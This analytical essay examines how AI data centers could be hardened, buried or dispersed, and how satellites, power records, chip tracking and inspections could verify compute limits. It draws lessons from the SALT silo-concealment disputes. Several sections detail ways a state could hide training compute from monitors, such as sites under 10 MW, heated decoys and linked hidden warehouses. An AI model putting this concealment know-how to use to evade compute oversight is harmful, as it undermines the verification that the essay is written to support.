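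None of these experiments comes close to the scale of the largest models. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, from 2025, has 2 trillion parameters, over 150 times as many as Google's distributed test model. At the end of 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest training runs over the internet had used about a thousandth as much computing as the leading models. The internet runs were growing about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold for the leading models, but Epoch AI doubted that they would catch up this decade. A government with its own fiber network and large sites wouldn't face most of the obstacles that internet runs do.

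There may also be a limit to how far training should be dispersed. Based on earlier DiLoCo experiments, Epoch AI estimates that going from one site to eight reduces effective computing by a factor of 1.5. If that pattern continues, twenty sites totaling 1 GW would do the work of only about 560 MW in one place, and 200 sites with the same total would do the work of about 360 MW. After the five weapons hit, the country with twenty sites would have lost more capacity but could still train faster, doing the work of about 450 MW compared with about 350 MW for the country with 200.

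This extrapolation is crude, and the newer Google results suggest the penalty may be much smaller. With eight groups of chips, Google's models scored 64.1% on standard tests, compared with 64.4% for conventional training. Results were slightly worse with sixteen groups, but the researchers expect larger models and more data to fix this. I would not be surprised if the penalty mostly disappeared at twenty sites, but 200 is far more than Google tested.

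### Why 200 small sites are hard to monitor

For running models, 200 sites of 5 MW are clearly safer than 20 sites of 50 MW. But a 5 MW site is smaller than the roughly 10 MW at which satellites can reliably find a data center. It could look like an ordinary warehouse with some extra cooling, yet it would hold about 3,300 to 5,000 H100-equivalents. Baker and colleagues define large-scale AI computing as the use of thousands of chips for several months, so a single site could be large enough to qualify.

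Concentration currently makes monitoring much easier. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, a public database based on satellite images and permits, covered an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing with only 86 sites. Researchers probably could not have compiled it if the owners had spread the same chips over thousands of warehouses.

Dispersal also makes inspections more expensive. If each site needs four week-long inspections a year and a team can travel 40 weeks a year, one team can cover ten sites. The inspectorate would then need two teams for 20 sites and 20 teams for 200. Small sites are quicker to inspect, but travel, equipment and negotiations over access don't shrink in proportion to a site's size.

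Inspectors can save effort by choosing sites at random. If they visit 40 of the 200, they have about a 90% chance of visiting at least one violator when ten sites are breaking the rules, but only a 20% chance when one is. Random visits can't find a site that isn't on the list, and chip records may not reveal it either. One hidden 5 MW site would hold only 0.5% as many chips as the declared gigawatt, and so few are easy to miss among broken and resold chips.

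A few hidden warehouses matter more because low-bandwidth training can combine them. Building Epoch AI's cable network would require digging trenches across many states, but a connection of a few gigabits per second looks like ordinary business traffic. The methods that would let a government keep training after an attack could also let it cheat on an agreement by training a model on hidden computers. Epoch AI warns that many proposals for regulating AI depend on internet training remaining far behind.

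### Declared sites, reserve sites and decoys

With declared dispersal, the government reports every site and lets inspectors visit, so protection comes only from the number of sites. Inspectors need more time to cover them all, but the government needn't hide anything from them, and it could make their work easier by choosing 20 sites instead of 200.

A reserve site is a building with power and cooling but no chips. If an attack wrecks a data center's building or power supply but leaves the servers intact, the operator can move them to the reserve site and restart. At around $12 million per megawatt, a 50 MW reserve site would cost $600 million, compared with $1.5 billion for one full of chips. The government can declare the site and inspectors can confirm that it is empty, but they would have to keep checking because the owner could fill it with undeclared chips in weeks. Moving chips between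 sites also makes it easier to show inspectors the same chips twice, unless each chip has a serial number or seal that inspectors can check.

Empty reserve sites can also draw weapons away from full ones if the enemy can't tell which are which. With twenty full sites and twenty identical empty ones, five weapons fired at random would destroy about 11% of the computing capacity, compared with 22.5% if there were no empty sites. The United States considered the same approach for its missiles, with many shelters for each one. The extra protection disappears once the enemy learns where the chips are.

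A decoy is a site made to look occupied. It might need to run electric heaters to fool a satellite that measures heat. At $50 per megawatt-hour, 50 MW of heat would cost about $22 million a year, which is cheap protection for a site worth $1.5 billion. But a decoy works by deceiving the sensors that an agreement would rely on. An owner could also hide a violation by moving chips out of a declared site and leaving heaters running in their place.

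A government can tell inspectors which of its sites are decoys if the attack it fears would come from a different country. The UAE could identify its decoys to American inspectors and still hope to fool Iran. In an agreement between the United States and China, each side would be identifying its decoys to the state most likely to attack it, so they would no longer protect its real sites.

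## What satellites and other sensors can still detect

Satellites can't photograph the chips inside a data center, so analysts identify the building by the equipment around it. Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists three features that together distinguish an AI data center from a warehouse or factory: cooling units with fans on top, a row of backup generators beside the building, and a substation. A large hall with only trucks and loading areas around it is probably a warehouse, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*.

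Analysts can use the same equipment to estimate how much computing is inside. At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 m across. From this, its model estimates 210.5 MW of cooling capacity, which almost exactly matches the building's permit. Other estimates are rougher, and Epoch AI expects its figure for a site's computing equipment to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth about 80% of the time if it has identified the cooling system correctly. For Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, the model gave an unrealistic 1.5 GW because the analysts had mistaken air-cooled condensers for cooling towers.

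Some images also show whether a site is running. Epoch AI's *CoreWeave Chester VA* describes an 82 MW site where analysts judged from colored streaks on the cooling fans that one building was operating. Satellite cameras often record each color at a slightly different moment, so spinning blades appear as colored streaks.

Burial hides the data hall from satellites but leaves most of this equipment outside. Dispersal leaves everything in the open, but if the sites are small enough, their equipment looks like that of an ordinary business.

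### Excavated rock and construction traffic

The Federation of American Scientists concludes that satellite images are better for following the construction of data centers than for finding unknown ones or watching finished ones operate. Its main example is a 100 MW site in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. The developer, Khazna, announced in April 2025 that the steel structures were complete, but an image from earlier that month shows that builders had not finished the foundations. Images of foundations can also suggest how many rows of racks a hall will hold. When a data center is built inside a mountain, satellites can show only the entrances, the traffic and the excavated rock.

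Burying a 100 MW data center would mean excavating roughly 200,000 to 600,000 m³ of rock, based on the earlier estimate of 2 to 6 million m³ for a gigawatt. xAI's Colossus data center in Memphis supports the lower end of that range. It has a published capacity of 300 MW, and Epoch AI puts its main buildings at 0.07 km². Assuming 10 m ceilings, their volume is about 230,000 m³ per 100 MW.

Broken rock takes up roughly 50% more space than solid rock, so a heap 10 m high would cover 3 to 9 hectares. Free images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites have pixels 10 m across, so the heap would fill 300 to 900 of them. If trucks carried the rock away in 25-tonne loads over two years, 35 to 110 full trucks would leave each working day.

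Analysts can tell from the heap how much rock was dug out, but not why. A two-lane road tunnel with a cross-section of 70 m² produces 200,000 m³ of rock in just under 3 km. A working mine has heaps already, and converting a disused mine might take little new digging. Still, if analysts have seen all the rock, they can put an upper limit on the size of the halls.

Construction would also be visible for longer. OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, needs a few thousand construction workers for around two years, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. If burial takes two to four times as long as ordinary construction, satellites could photograph the site for several more years. Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that, besides satellites, geophysical methods for detecting underground construction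 are already in use.

Dispersal, by contrast, reduces the visible construction at each site. A 50 MW site is still a large project, but fitting 5 MW of chips into an existing warehouse may involve hardly any visible construction.

### Where 100 MW of heat can go

Burial doesn't reduce the heat, so a 100 MW site still needs the 2.4 m³ of cooling water per second mentioned earlier if the water warms by 10°C. The figure follows from the energy needed to warm a cubic meter of water by 1°C, about 4.2 megajoules, and the 100 megajoules that the site releases every second:

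water flow = 100 / (4.2 × 10) ≈ 2.4 m³ per second

If the water warms by only 5°C instead of 10°C, the site needs twice as much. Google's Omaha permit gives a flow of 144,480 gallons a minute, or about 9.1 m³ per second, for roughly 210 MW. That implies the water warms by about 5.5°C. Scaling the flow to 100 MW and a 10°C rise again gives 2.4 m³ per second.

In Omaha, the water circulates between the building and the cooling towers, which pass the heat to the air. A tunnel with towers at its entrance would look much the same from above, and analysts could count the fans. A tunnel without towers has to discharge the warm water somewhere. Once mixed in, the discharge would warm a small river (50 m³ per second) by about 0.5°C and a large one (1,000 m³ per second) by less than 0.03°C, although the water at the outlet would still be 10°C warmer than the river.

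The surrounding rock can't absorb this much heat. Storing one year's output by warming rock 20°C would take about 70 million m³ of rock, a block more than 400 m on each side, but heat spreads only about 10 m into rock in a year. Heat from a hall under 50 m of rock would therefore take decades to warm the ground above it, so an infrared satellite image can only show where the cooling system releases the heat.

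Infrared images can reveal a lot about data centers at the surface. The British company SatVu (2025) published a thermal image of a bitcoin-mining data center in Texas, at 3.5 m resolution, that shows its cooling systems and substations operating. SatVu was advertising its own satellite, and analysts already knew about the site. Scher and Thiergart suggest looking for buildings that stay within a narrow temperature range all day, because the chips inside run constantly.

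Warm water is harder to detect. Satellites have tracked warm water from a South Korean nuclear plant of about 5,900 MW up to 100 km away, according to *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026). But a nuclear plant of that size gives off more than a hundred times as much heat as a 100 MW data center. By the paper's calculations, releasing 150 MW of heat into a calm lake would raise the surface temperature by about 0.7°C, or 2.4°C in summer, when the warm water stays near the top. In most open coastal water, the change would be smaller than the natural variation of 0.3 to 0.5°C.

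### Power supply and ground vibration

A buried hall needs about the same substation as one on the surface. At Colossus, the local utility had said that one new substation would supply 150 MW. Images showed another of roughly the same size, so the Federation of American Scientists inferred that it could also supply about 150 MW, which matches the utility's announcements. Estimating capacity from images is harder in some countries. Substations in China are often indoors, although cables still come out of the building, and some in the UAE are indoors because of the heat.

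Utilities can look for customers whose demand stays high and nearly flat day and night. But a steady 10 MW load could just as well be a smelter, a paper mill or a cryptocurrency mine (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026, *How to Catch a GPU*). The United States has 137 known cryptocurrency mines, with an average capacity of 75 MW. A foreign government would also need the utility's cooperation to see the demand records.

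A site that generates its own electricity doesn't appear in those records, but its generators and fuel supply may be visible. Gas turbines have exhaust stacks and air intakes, and a 100 MW site running on diesel would need about twenty road tankers a day. Aerial photographs of xAI's Colossus site in 2025 showed 35 gas turbines, although the company had permits for 15.

Fans, pumps and compressors make the ground vibrate, and seismic sensors can detect the vibrations through rock that blocks cameras and infrared. But the sensors have to be close to the suspected site, so Koopmanschap and Barten treat them as a way to confirm a suspicion. They add that damping could prevent detection. Monitoring 200 small sites this way would cost far more than monitoring one tunnel, and each site would produce a weaker signal.

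Dispersed sites that train a model jointly have to send updates over outside cables, which creates a signal that burial doesn't. With the low-bandwidth methods described earlier, though, this traffic is easy to overlook.

### Why 10 MW is the usual threshold

Koopmanschap and Barten, of the nonprofit Existential Risk Observatory, ask how small a data center can get before monitoring fails. Satellites, they conclude, reliably find sites above about 10 MW, which they equate with 10,000 H100-equivalents. Their main reason is that the cooling equipment becomes less distinctive at smaller sizes:

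| H100-equivalents | Steady demand | Typical cooling equipment | Where else it is common |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chiller plants | Mostly much larger buildings |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Small packaged air conditioners | 43% of US commercial buildings |

A hall for 10,000 H100-equivalents needs only about 2,000 m². In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above 18,500 m² have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones, so a row of towers beside a 2,000 m² hall is unusual. A data center with 100 H100-equivalents fits into a 12-meter shipping container.

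The direct evidence for the threshold comes from one test of a classifier that Joshua Clymer published in 2025. The classifier is a program that labels buildings as data centers or something else. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it found every data center above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below, but four is a small number, and their sizes were only 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW.

This means the sample had no sites between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the real threshold could be anywhere in that range, or a little above 10 MW if the sample had few sites of that size. Koopmanschap and Barten don't give the sample's total, so the perfect score above 10 MW is hard to interpret. If Clymer tested 20 large sites and found them all, the true miss rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. With 100 sites, it could be no higher than about 3%.

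The usefulness of a nationwide search also depends on its false-alarm rate. If a classifier wrongly flags 0.1% of a million commercial buildings, inspectors get 1,000 false leads. Scher and Thiergart warn that data centers may be hard to tell from other industrial buildings by satellite, and that satellites are unlikely to distinguish AI data centers from ordinary ones.

Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their number rests on a single analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better. But newer chips will keep increasing the amount of computing that fits under 10 MW. Epoch AI's *Fluidstack Lake Mariner* describes a site where 16 MW runs 20,000 H100-equivalents, or 12,500 per 10 MW.

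### When the owner is trying to hide the site

Clymer's data centers were presumably not disguised. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that monitors can't rule out deliberately hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although hiding 100,000 would be difficult. They acknowledge that they have not investigated concealment enough and that the range is very uncertain.

The range matters because sites within it can train large models. Meta trained Llama 3 405B on 16,384 H100s, so a hidden site with 20,000 could have trained it too. Hidden sites of this size would matter much less to an agreement meant only to prevent training runs on 500,000 chips, unless the owner could link several of them.

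Several weak detection methods can work well together. If four independent methods each have a 50% chance of finding a site, the chance that at least one succeeds is 94%. But burial can weaken several at once. If it cuts each chance to 20%, the combined chance falls to 59%. These percentages are illustrative, since no public study has measured them for buried data centers.

### What staff and chip purchases can reveal

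Neither burial nor dispersal reduces the number of chips a government has to buy. Data centers also need many other specialized parts, and Baker and colleagues suggest that suppliers' documents could help inspectors choose which sites to visit. Insiders are another source of information. A buried site involves tunnelers as well as the usual technicians, but the tunnelers need not know what the site is for. Dispersal leaves fewer traces at each location, because a small site employs fewer people and attracts less public attention.

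Chip records provide a rough upper limit on the size of a hidden data center. Using Epoch AI's data, Koopmanschap and Barten report that researchers can trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the company that owns them. Of the remaining 4.5 million, they attribute 1.12 million to China as a whole and 3.36 million to smaller or unknown owners. They expect that researchers could trace many of these too, which would leave about a million chips unaccounted for. A hidden data center could then hold at most about that many.

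The chip counts here are in H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's share at about 5 million, roughly a quarter of the world's total, which implies a total of about 20 million. A site with a million H100-equivalents would draw 1 to 1.5 GW and would be hard to hide for physical reasons alone, so the chip records add little to the limit of about 100,000 that Koopmanschap and Barten derive from physical signs.

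The limit is also very uncertain. Epoch AI estimates that Google's own TPU chips are equivalent to between 3.1 and 4.5 million H100s, and that 1.4 million gap is larger than the million left over. The totals also exclude smuggled chips. Epoch AI cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 100,000 Nvidia A100s and H100s to China in 2024. Even if most were the weaker A100s, they could fill a site with the computing power of tens of thousands of H100s.

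Most importantly, a government could hide chips even if everyone knows who owns them. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* infers ownership from company disclosures, analysts' estimates and media reports, and does not track locations. Epoch AI's separate database of data centers covered about 45% of the world's AI computing by 6 November 2026, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 78%. This is up from the 15% reported in Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, but the database still leaves out many sites below 100 MW.

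Inspectors under an agreement would have better information. If they tracked every new chip from the factory to a declared site, as Koopmanschap and Barten propose, hidden sites could hold only chips that were made before the agreement and that inspectors hadn't seen. The number of these chips would fall as they broke or became obsolete.

### Data centers on the seabed

An underwater data center is a sealed pod on the seabed that gets power through a cable from shore and releases heat into the sea. Microsoft kept one with 864 servers off Orkney in Scotland from 2018 to 2020. It drew 240 kW, and its servers failed about an eighth as often as similar ones on land, but Microsoft ended the project in 2024. The Chinese company Highlander operates commercial pods off Hainan at a depth of about 35 m.

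Teague and colleagues examine whether a state could hide 100,000 H100-equivalents in sealed underwater pods. The site would need 150 to 200 MW, which means 75 to 100 pods at 2 MW each, spread over 2 to 9 hectares. No independently verified underwater pod has used as much as 2 MW. Power and cooling look manageable, but repairs do not, because technicians in large training runs constantly clean fiber connections and replace failed links, which nobody can do inside a sealed pod. The owner would need to install many spare parts and connections before sealing the pods.

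Once the pods were running, they would be hard to find. Optical satellites and radar can't see them through 30 m of seawater, and their heat would usually be indistinguishable from natural variation. Transformers hum at 100 or 120 Hz, and Teague and colleagues estimate that an underwater microphone could detect a whole cluster from 5 to 20 km away. A microphone that close would generally be within the 22 km of territorial sea, where a foreign state would need permission to place it. Ships and wind farms produce the same tone, so confirming the source would probably require a robotic submarine with sonar.

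Construction would be much easier to notice. Only about 14 to 17 countries can build full-size submarines, and Teague and colleagues assume that similar shipyards would have to make the pods. Perhaps 20 to 30 ships can lay the necessary power cables, and most commercial ships broadcast their positions. Satellites might also spot repair visits.

Teague and colleagues therefore consider underground sites and disguised industrial buildings more likely routes than pods for a state that wanted to cheat. Technicians can walk into both. An industrial building also has ordinary deliveries and staff and needs little unusual construction, whereas an underground site requires a mine or an excavation. The study does not repeat its heat and sound calculations for sites on land, so the ranking is a judgment about relative difficulty. Still, pods are so much harder to maintain that the ranking seems right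 for training. It is less clear for running finished models, because an operator can send requests to another pod when one fails.

### What burial hides best

Burial is best at hiding a site's purpose. Analysts recognize a data center by its combination of a hall, cooling units, generators and a substation. When the hall is underground, the remaining equipment could belong to a mine, a military base or a factory.

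Burial is less effective at hiding how much computing a site holds. If analysts know or suspect that a tunnel contains a data center, they can estimate its power from the substation and any visible cooling. The number of H100-equivalents is less certain, because a megawatt can power 700 of them or well over 1,000, depending on the chips. Water cooling, indoor equipment and on-site generation make the estimate less accurate.

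The existence of a buried 100 MW data center is probably the hardest thing about it to hide, because years of excavation leave so much rock. Western intelligence agencies found Iran's Fordow enrichment plant while it was still under construction, and Fordow was smaller than a 100 MW data center would be. The exceptions are data centers built in old mines and tunnels that a state dug before anyone was looking. Dispersing the computing across sites well below 10 MW each hides their existence very well and requires no excavation.

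Inspectors at a declared tunnel already know its location and stated purpose, but they need on-site design checks to rule out an extra hall. If the sites are small and undeclared, inspectors don't know which of thousands of buildings to enter. The difference between locating a site and knowing what happens inside it also matters in the dispute over whether rivals could observe an AI project well enough to deter it. Rivals may know that a tunnel exists, and even how much power it uses, without knowing what model is training there.

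## Missile silos: how SALT I allowed hardening and banned concealment

A missile silo is a vertical shaft of concrete and steel that holds one missile under a heavy door. According to the Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* (1978), the United States had about 1,054 launchers for intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) when the two countries signed SALT I in 1972, and the Soviet Union had about 1,618. Most of these launchers were silos. Each government wanted to strengthen its own silos against attack and to count the other's from space. The part of SALT I that limited offensive missiles, the *Interim Agreement* (1972), allowed both.

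### What an owner could do to a silo

Article I stopped both countries from starting new fixed ICBM launchers after 1 July 1972, though they could finish those already under construction. Article II barred them from converting launchers for light or older missiles into launchers for modern heavy ones. The United States worried most about the SS-9, a very large Soviet missile that might carry several warheads. Article III limited missile submarines, and Article IV let both sides modernize and replace their existing missiles and launchers.

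Article V banned deliberate concealment and forbade each side from interfering with the other's national technical means. But the concealment ban did not require either side to change its "current construction, assembly, conversion, or overhaul practices", so a shipyard that had always built submarines under a roof could presumably continue to do so.

The agreement never mentions hardening, so we can only infer that it was legal. Article IV's permission to modernize seems broad enough to cover a thicker door, more concrete, or springs that protect the missile from ground shock. Such work means a warhead must land closer to destroy the silo, but it doesn't add a launcher or move the silo from where satellites have already found it. American negotiators also did not want to keep missiles vulnerable. On 9 May 1972 they stated that later talks should reduce threats to the "survivability of our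 respective strategic retaliatory forces".

Builders who open up a silo to strengthen it can also enlarge it for a bigger missile, so the two sides agreed that modernization would not increase a silo's dimensions by more than 10 to 15%. Sidney Graybeal, who worked on the American side throughout SALT I, explained in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979) that the limit kept the Soviet Union from putting an SS-9 into a silo built for the much smaller SS-11.

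The wording left some doubt about how much larger a silo could get. A silo 4 m wide and 20 m deep has a volume of about 251 m³. Making it 15% wider increases the volume by 32%, to 332 m³, because volume depends on the square of the width. Making it 15% deeper as well raises the volume to 382 m³, 52% more than the original. Paul Nitze, another American negotiator, told Congress that the increase applied to one dimension, or possibly to a combination, but not to both in full. The Heritage Foundation still treated a 52% increase as a possible reading.

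SALT II, the *Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* (1979), removed the doubt. It capped the increase at 32% of the silo's original internal volume, the same increase as making a silo 15% wider at the same depth, and let the owner choose between width and depth. Because the cap applied to internal volume, an owner could add concrete around the outside of the shaft without counting against it.

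### The Standing Consultative Commission

The other half of SALT I, the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, limited defenses against missiles. It also provided for a Standing Consultative Commission, where the two governments could discuss compliance with both agreements. Each side sent a commissioner, a deputy and advisers. They met in Geneva at least twice a year from 1973, and Graybeal led the American side until late 1976.

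The commission had no neutral members and could not issue a verdict. If one side asked about something its satellites had detected, the other could explain it, change it, or refuse to do either. In the United States, intelligence agencies and a working group studied the evidence, and the president decided whether to raise the question. The meetings were private, and neither commissioner was supposed to publish the proceedings without the other's consent. Graybeal told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that privacy helped because the two sides could clear up ambiguous cases before outsiders declared them violations.

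The commission spent most of its time on practical rules for carrying out the agreements. For example, SALT I let each country add some submarine missiles if it dismantled older launchers, and the minutes in the CIA's *US/USSR Standing Consultative Commission* (1974) contain detailed instructions for dismantling them. The owner of an old silo had to remove the door, the launch tube and the upper structure, then leave the hole open for six months before filling it with earth. Reactivating the silo had to be detectable by national technical means and could not be substantially quicker than building a new one. The owner had to finish dismantling each replaced ICBM launcher within four months of the new submarine's first sea trials.

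The Soviet Union missed that deadline for 41 launchers in early 1976. The United States had decided to raise the matter, but the Soviet side admitted the delay first. It promised to finish by 1 June and agreed not to begin sea trials of any more replacement submarines until then. The State Department reported that the Soviet Union met both conditions. Graybeal called this the only clear violation he knew of, and it breached the commission's procedures rather than the limits.

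The number of complaints from each side was a poor guide to who was misbehaving. Graybeal's successor, Robert Buchheim, testified that Soviet officials insisted on raising roughly as many questions as they had to answer. They once asked about 177 American launchers that had been out of use since 1966, some of which the government had sold to private buyers. Graybeal thought only one Soviet complaint was legitimate, the one about shelters over American silos.

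### American shelters over Minuteman silos

Minuteman was the main American ICBM, with 1,000 silos on the northern plains and in Missouri. From 1962 to 1972, crews building or modernizing these silos worked under shelters of 28 or 65 m² that kept out the weather. In 1973 they began using prefabricated shelters of about 250 m² for modernization and hardening work. According to the State Department's 1979 compliance report, printed with the Senate hearing, 4 to 12 of these were in place at any one time. Each shelter stayed over its silo for 10 days to 4 weeks, depending on the weather.

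Shelters covered only about 1% of the Minuteman silos at once, but they moved to other silos as the work progressed. For up to a month at a time, Soviet analysts could not see whether a crew was strengthening a silo or altering it for a different missile. The Soviet side argued in the commission that the shelters were deliberate concealment under Article V and that the United States should stop using them. The American side answered that the shelters served only to protect the work from the weather.

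Both could have been right about the facts, since a roof that keeps out snow also blocks cameras. The American legal position had a weak point, though. Article V protected practices that were current when the agreement was signed. The United States could say that it had always used shelters, but the large ones came later and covered nearly four times the area of the biggest earlier ones.

In early 1977 the two sides confirmed that neither should cover ICBM silos with shelters that impeded verification. The United States then cut the size of its shelters by almost half. The Soviet side replied that the smaller shelters still impeded verification. American officials said they had complied with the agreement all along and saw no need to do more.

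The dispute came back in November 1978, during the negotiations on SALT II. That treaty was going to set a separate limit on missiles with several warheads, so each side needed to tell which silos held them. Minuteman II carried one warhead and Minuteman III carried up to three, but Soviet negotiators said that they had trouble telling the two kinds of silo apart and that the shelters made this harder. The United States offered to give up the shelters and stopped using them in May 1979, but it still maintained that they had never been deliberate concealment.

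The negotiators then wrote the outcome into SALT II. A common understanding attached to Article XV stated that neither side would use shelters over ICBM silos if they impeded verification by national technical means. The shelter's purpose no longer mattered, so a government that covered a silo only to keep rain off the concrete would have to remove the cover if it blocked the other side's view.

SALT II also required the commission to consider cases where one side had unintentionally impeded verification, so either government could raise a problem without accusing the other of cheating. The United States never ratified the treaty, but both governments said for several years that they would respect its limits.

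The State Department's account contains no Soviet objection to the hardening itself. The United States could keep its stronger silos as long as it did the work in the open. For a data center, the equivalent risk is a temporary roof over the construction site. The roof might be gone before the building opens, but other states would already have missed their best chance to see the foundations or count the underground halls.

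### Soviet silos that held no missiles

In 1973 the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was building additional silos, different in design from the existing ones, at some of its missile bases. If they were for ICBMs, they violated Article I, which banned all new launchers. The Heritage Foundation put their number at about 150, which would have increased the Soviet ICBM force by roughly 9%.

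The Soviets said that the silos were hardened launch-control centers, where crews command and fire the missiles. This was plausible, since missiles that survive an attack are of little use if nobody can launch them, and American Minuteman crews also worked in buried capsules. But the Heritage Foundation cited reports that the new silos were cylindrical, with doors that could be blown away and suspension equipment like that of a missile launcher. However, a shaft that protects a crew from ground shock may look a lot like one that protects a missile.

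The United States raised the question in early 1975, at a special session of the commission held at its request. Discussions continued through 1975 and 1976 while American intelligence agencies gathered more information. In early 1977 the United States accepted that the silos were for launch control and closed the discussion without requiring the Soviet Union to remove or alter anything. The State Department did not disclose which evidence led to this conclusion. The United States kept watching in case the activity changed.

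Reaching that conclusion had taken about four years from the discovery, a long time for a question that Graybeal ranked second in importance among the eight the United States raised. The delay did limited harm. Even the Heritage Foundation, which was generally suspicious of Soviet conduct, thought it implausible that Moscow would risk installing 150 illegal missiles in silos that the United States was bound to notice.

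The Heritage Foundation's remaining worry was that the Soviet Union might convert the silos later. It noted that the State Department had not said whether the old control centers had been dismantled. If they still worked, the new silos might be free for another purpose. The question was fair, but a conversion would have required bringing missiles and launch equipment to 150 sites, and American satellites would have had a good chance of seeing at least some of it.

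A country that buries both military command posts and data centers could unintentionally cause the same confusion, because hardening would make the permitted facilities look more like the limited ones. Its explanation would be more credible if inspectors could go inside.

### Did the word "deliberate" leave too much room?

To prove deliberate concealment, a government has to show what the other side intended, and satellite images can't show that. In the shelter dispute, Soviet satellites could photograph the shelters, but the photographs couldn't prove that the shelters were meant for anything more than keeping the crews dry.

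The Heritage Foundation saw this kind of ambiguity throughout Article V, but it most sharply criticized the exemption for current practices, which it said "virtually invites circumvention". Its main example was a report that the Soviet Union had put canvas covers and planking over parts of its submarine yards. Soviet officials replied that yards had used such covers long before SALT I. On that reading, a government that had concealed more before signing would be allowed to conceal more afterwards.

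American negotiators had seen the danger and declared on 20 May 1972 that Article V was especially important for submarines in the yards or at their berths, but the Soviet Union had not agreed to this statement. The Heritage Foundation wanted to reverse the burden of proof, so that a government covering its work would have to show that the work was legal. That would make complaints easier to win, but a government would have to reveal at least some of what it was hiding to clear itself.

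Graybeal defended the vague wording before the Senate Foreign Relations Committee. He argued that a precise definition of concealment would have invited the Soviet Union to design around it, while general language allowed the United States to challenge almost anything that worried it. A precise definition might also have revealed what American intelligence needed to see. For example, if the agreement had listed the radio channels a missile had to leave unencrypted during a test, Soviet engineers could have worked out which ones the United States used.

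The results partly support him. The State Department found that Soviet concealment around strategic weapons programs increased substantially during 1974, although it never prevented the United States from checking compliance. The United States complained, and by early 1975 the concealment no longer seemed to be increasing. But the Heritage Foundation pointed out that it may still have been going on.

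A clearer success came in 1977, when the United States saw a large net over a test silo that the Soviet Union was converting. The net could have hidden an illegal increase in the silo's size. The Soviet side denied that the agreement applied to this activity, but later took the net down.

In both this case and the Minuteman one, the accused government removed the cover without admitting wrongdoing. The vague wording gave each side a reason to complain, and the commission let it do so quietly. That was often enough to change behavior, even though the two sides never agreed on what "deliberate" meant. Graybeal was defending a process he had helped run, but his word is not the only evidence for his case, since the United States also gave up something it wanted to keep.

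These concessions were easy to make, however, because a crew can take down a tent or a net in a day and work in the rain. The owner of a data center under 50 m of rock can't remove the rock, whatever the original reason for building there. If other states complain that the rock blocks their view, the owner has to offer them another way to check. The Interim Agreement did not provide one for silos because it relied entirely on national technical means.

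### Why negotiators could count silos

The United States had originally thought about limiting missiles. Graybeal told the committee that its focus shifted to launchers around 1966, because American satellites and other systems could monitor them more easily. A missile can sit in a warehouse, but a silo is a large hole in the ground that takes a long time to dig and stays in one place. (Mobile missiles, which became a problem later, don't stay in one place.)

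One silo also held one launcher, so the number of silos was a good measure of how many missiles a country could fire from them at once. If the United States overlooked one Soviet silo, it missed only about 0.06% of Soviet ICBM launchers. By contrast, the 86 data centers that Epoch AI had counted by September 2026 held an average of about 0.5% of the world's AI computing each. Some held far more, so an agreement that only counted buildings could miss a great deal of computing by overlooking one.

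Silo counts were much less informative about the missiles inside. The Soviet Union replaced many of its SS-11s, which had a volume of 69 m³, with SS-19s of about 100 m³. American intelligence did not find that the silos had been enlarged by more than the agreed 10 to 15%, so a missile roughly 45% larger could fit in a silo that still met the rule. The United States had declared in 1972 that it would treat such a missile as heavy, but the Soviet Union had rejected that definition. SALT I also did not limit the number of warheads per missile.

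SALT II dealt with part of this by linking what a silo held to how it looked. If either side had tested a type of launcher with a missile that carried several independently aimed warheads, every operational launcher of that type counted as holding such a missile. New or converted launchers for these missiles had to look different from the outside, so the two governments could count the silos in each category without looking inside.

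A data center's appearance reveals less about its contents. A building with 60,000 m² of floor would hold about 100 MW of equipment at the density that the Norwegian operator Lefdal has advertised, but it could hold 300 MW with modern AI racks. At 700 to 1,250 H100-equivalents per megawatt, its capacity could be anywhere from 70,000 to 375,000 H100-equivalents, and the owner could move from one end of that range towards the other by replacing the racks and upgrading the power and cooling.

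Limiting power capacity would be better than limiting floor area. A 100 MW cap would narrow the range to between 70,000 and 125,000 H100-equivalents, but an agreement would have to either revise the cap as chips improved or count the chips directly.

Even an exact count of chips would not show whether they were being used to answer customers' questions or to train a forbidden model. SALT I did not have this problem because it limited the launchers themselves.

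## Mobile missiles and multiple shelters: how hidden positions were made countable

Countries could count each other's silos by satellite because silos don't move. A missile on a truck is harder both to destroy and to count because an adversary doesn't know where it is. If a satellite photographs 40 launchers on Monday and 35 in another region on Thursday, the country may own 75 launchers, or it may own 40 and have moved most of them. A treaty requires an accurate total, but a government that reported the position of every launcher would lose the protection that mobility provides.

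### From a ban to a count

The United States first tried to ban mobile missiles because they would be difficult to verify, according to The Aerospace Corporation (2021). Soviet negotiators saw no reason to extend the SALT I freeze to mobile launchers, since neither side had any, so it covered only fixed ones. In May 1972, the United States declared that deploying land-mobile ICBMs while SALT I was in force would be inconsistent with the agreement's objectives. The Soviet Union had not agreed to this, so the declaration served as a warning but was not binding.

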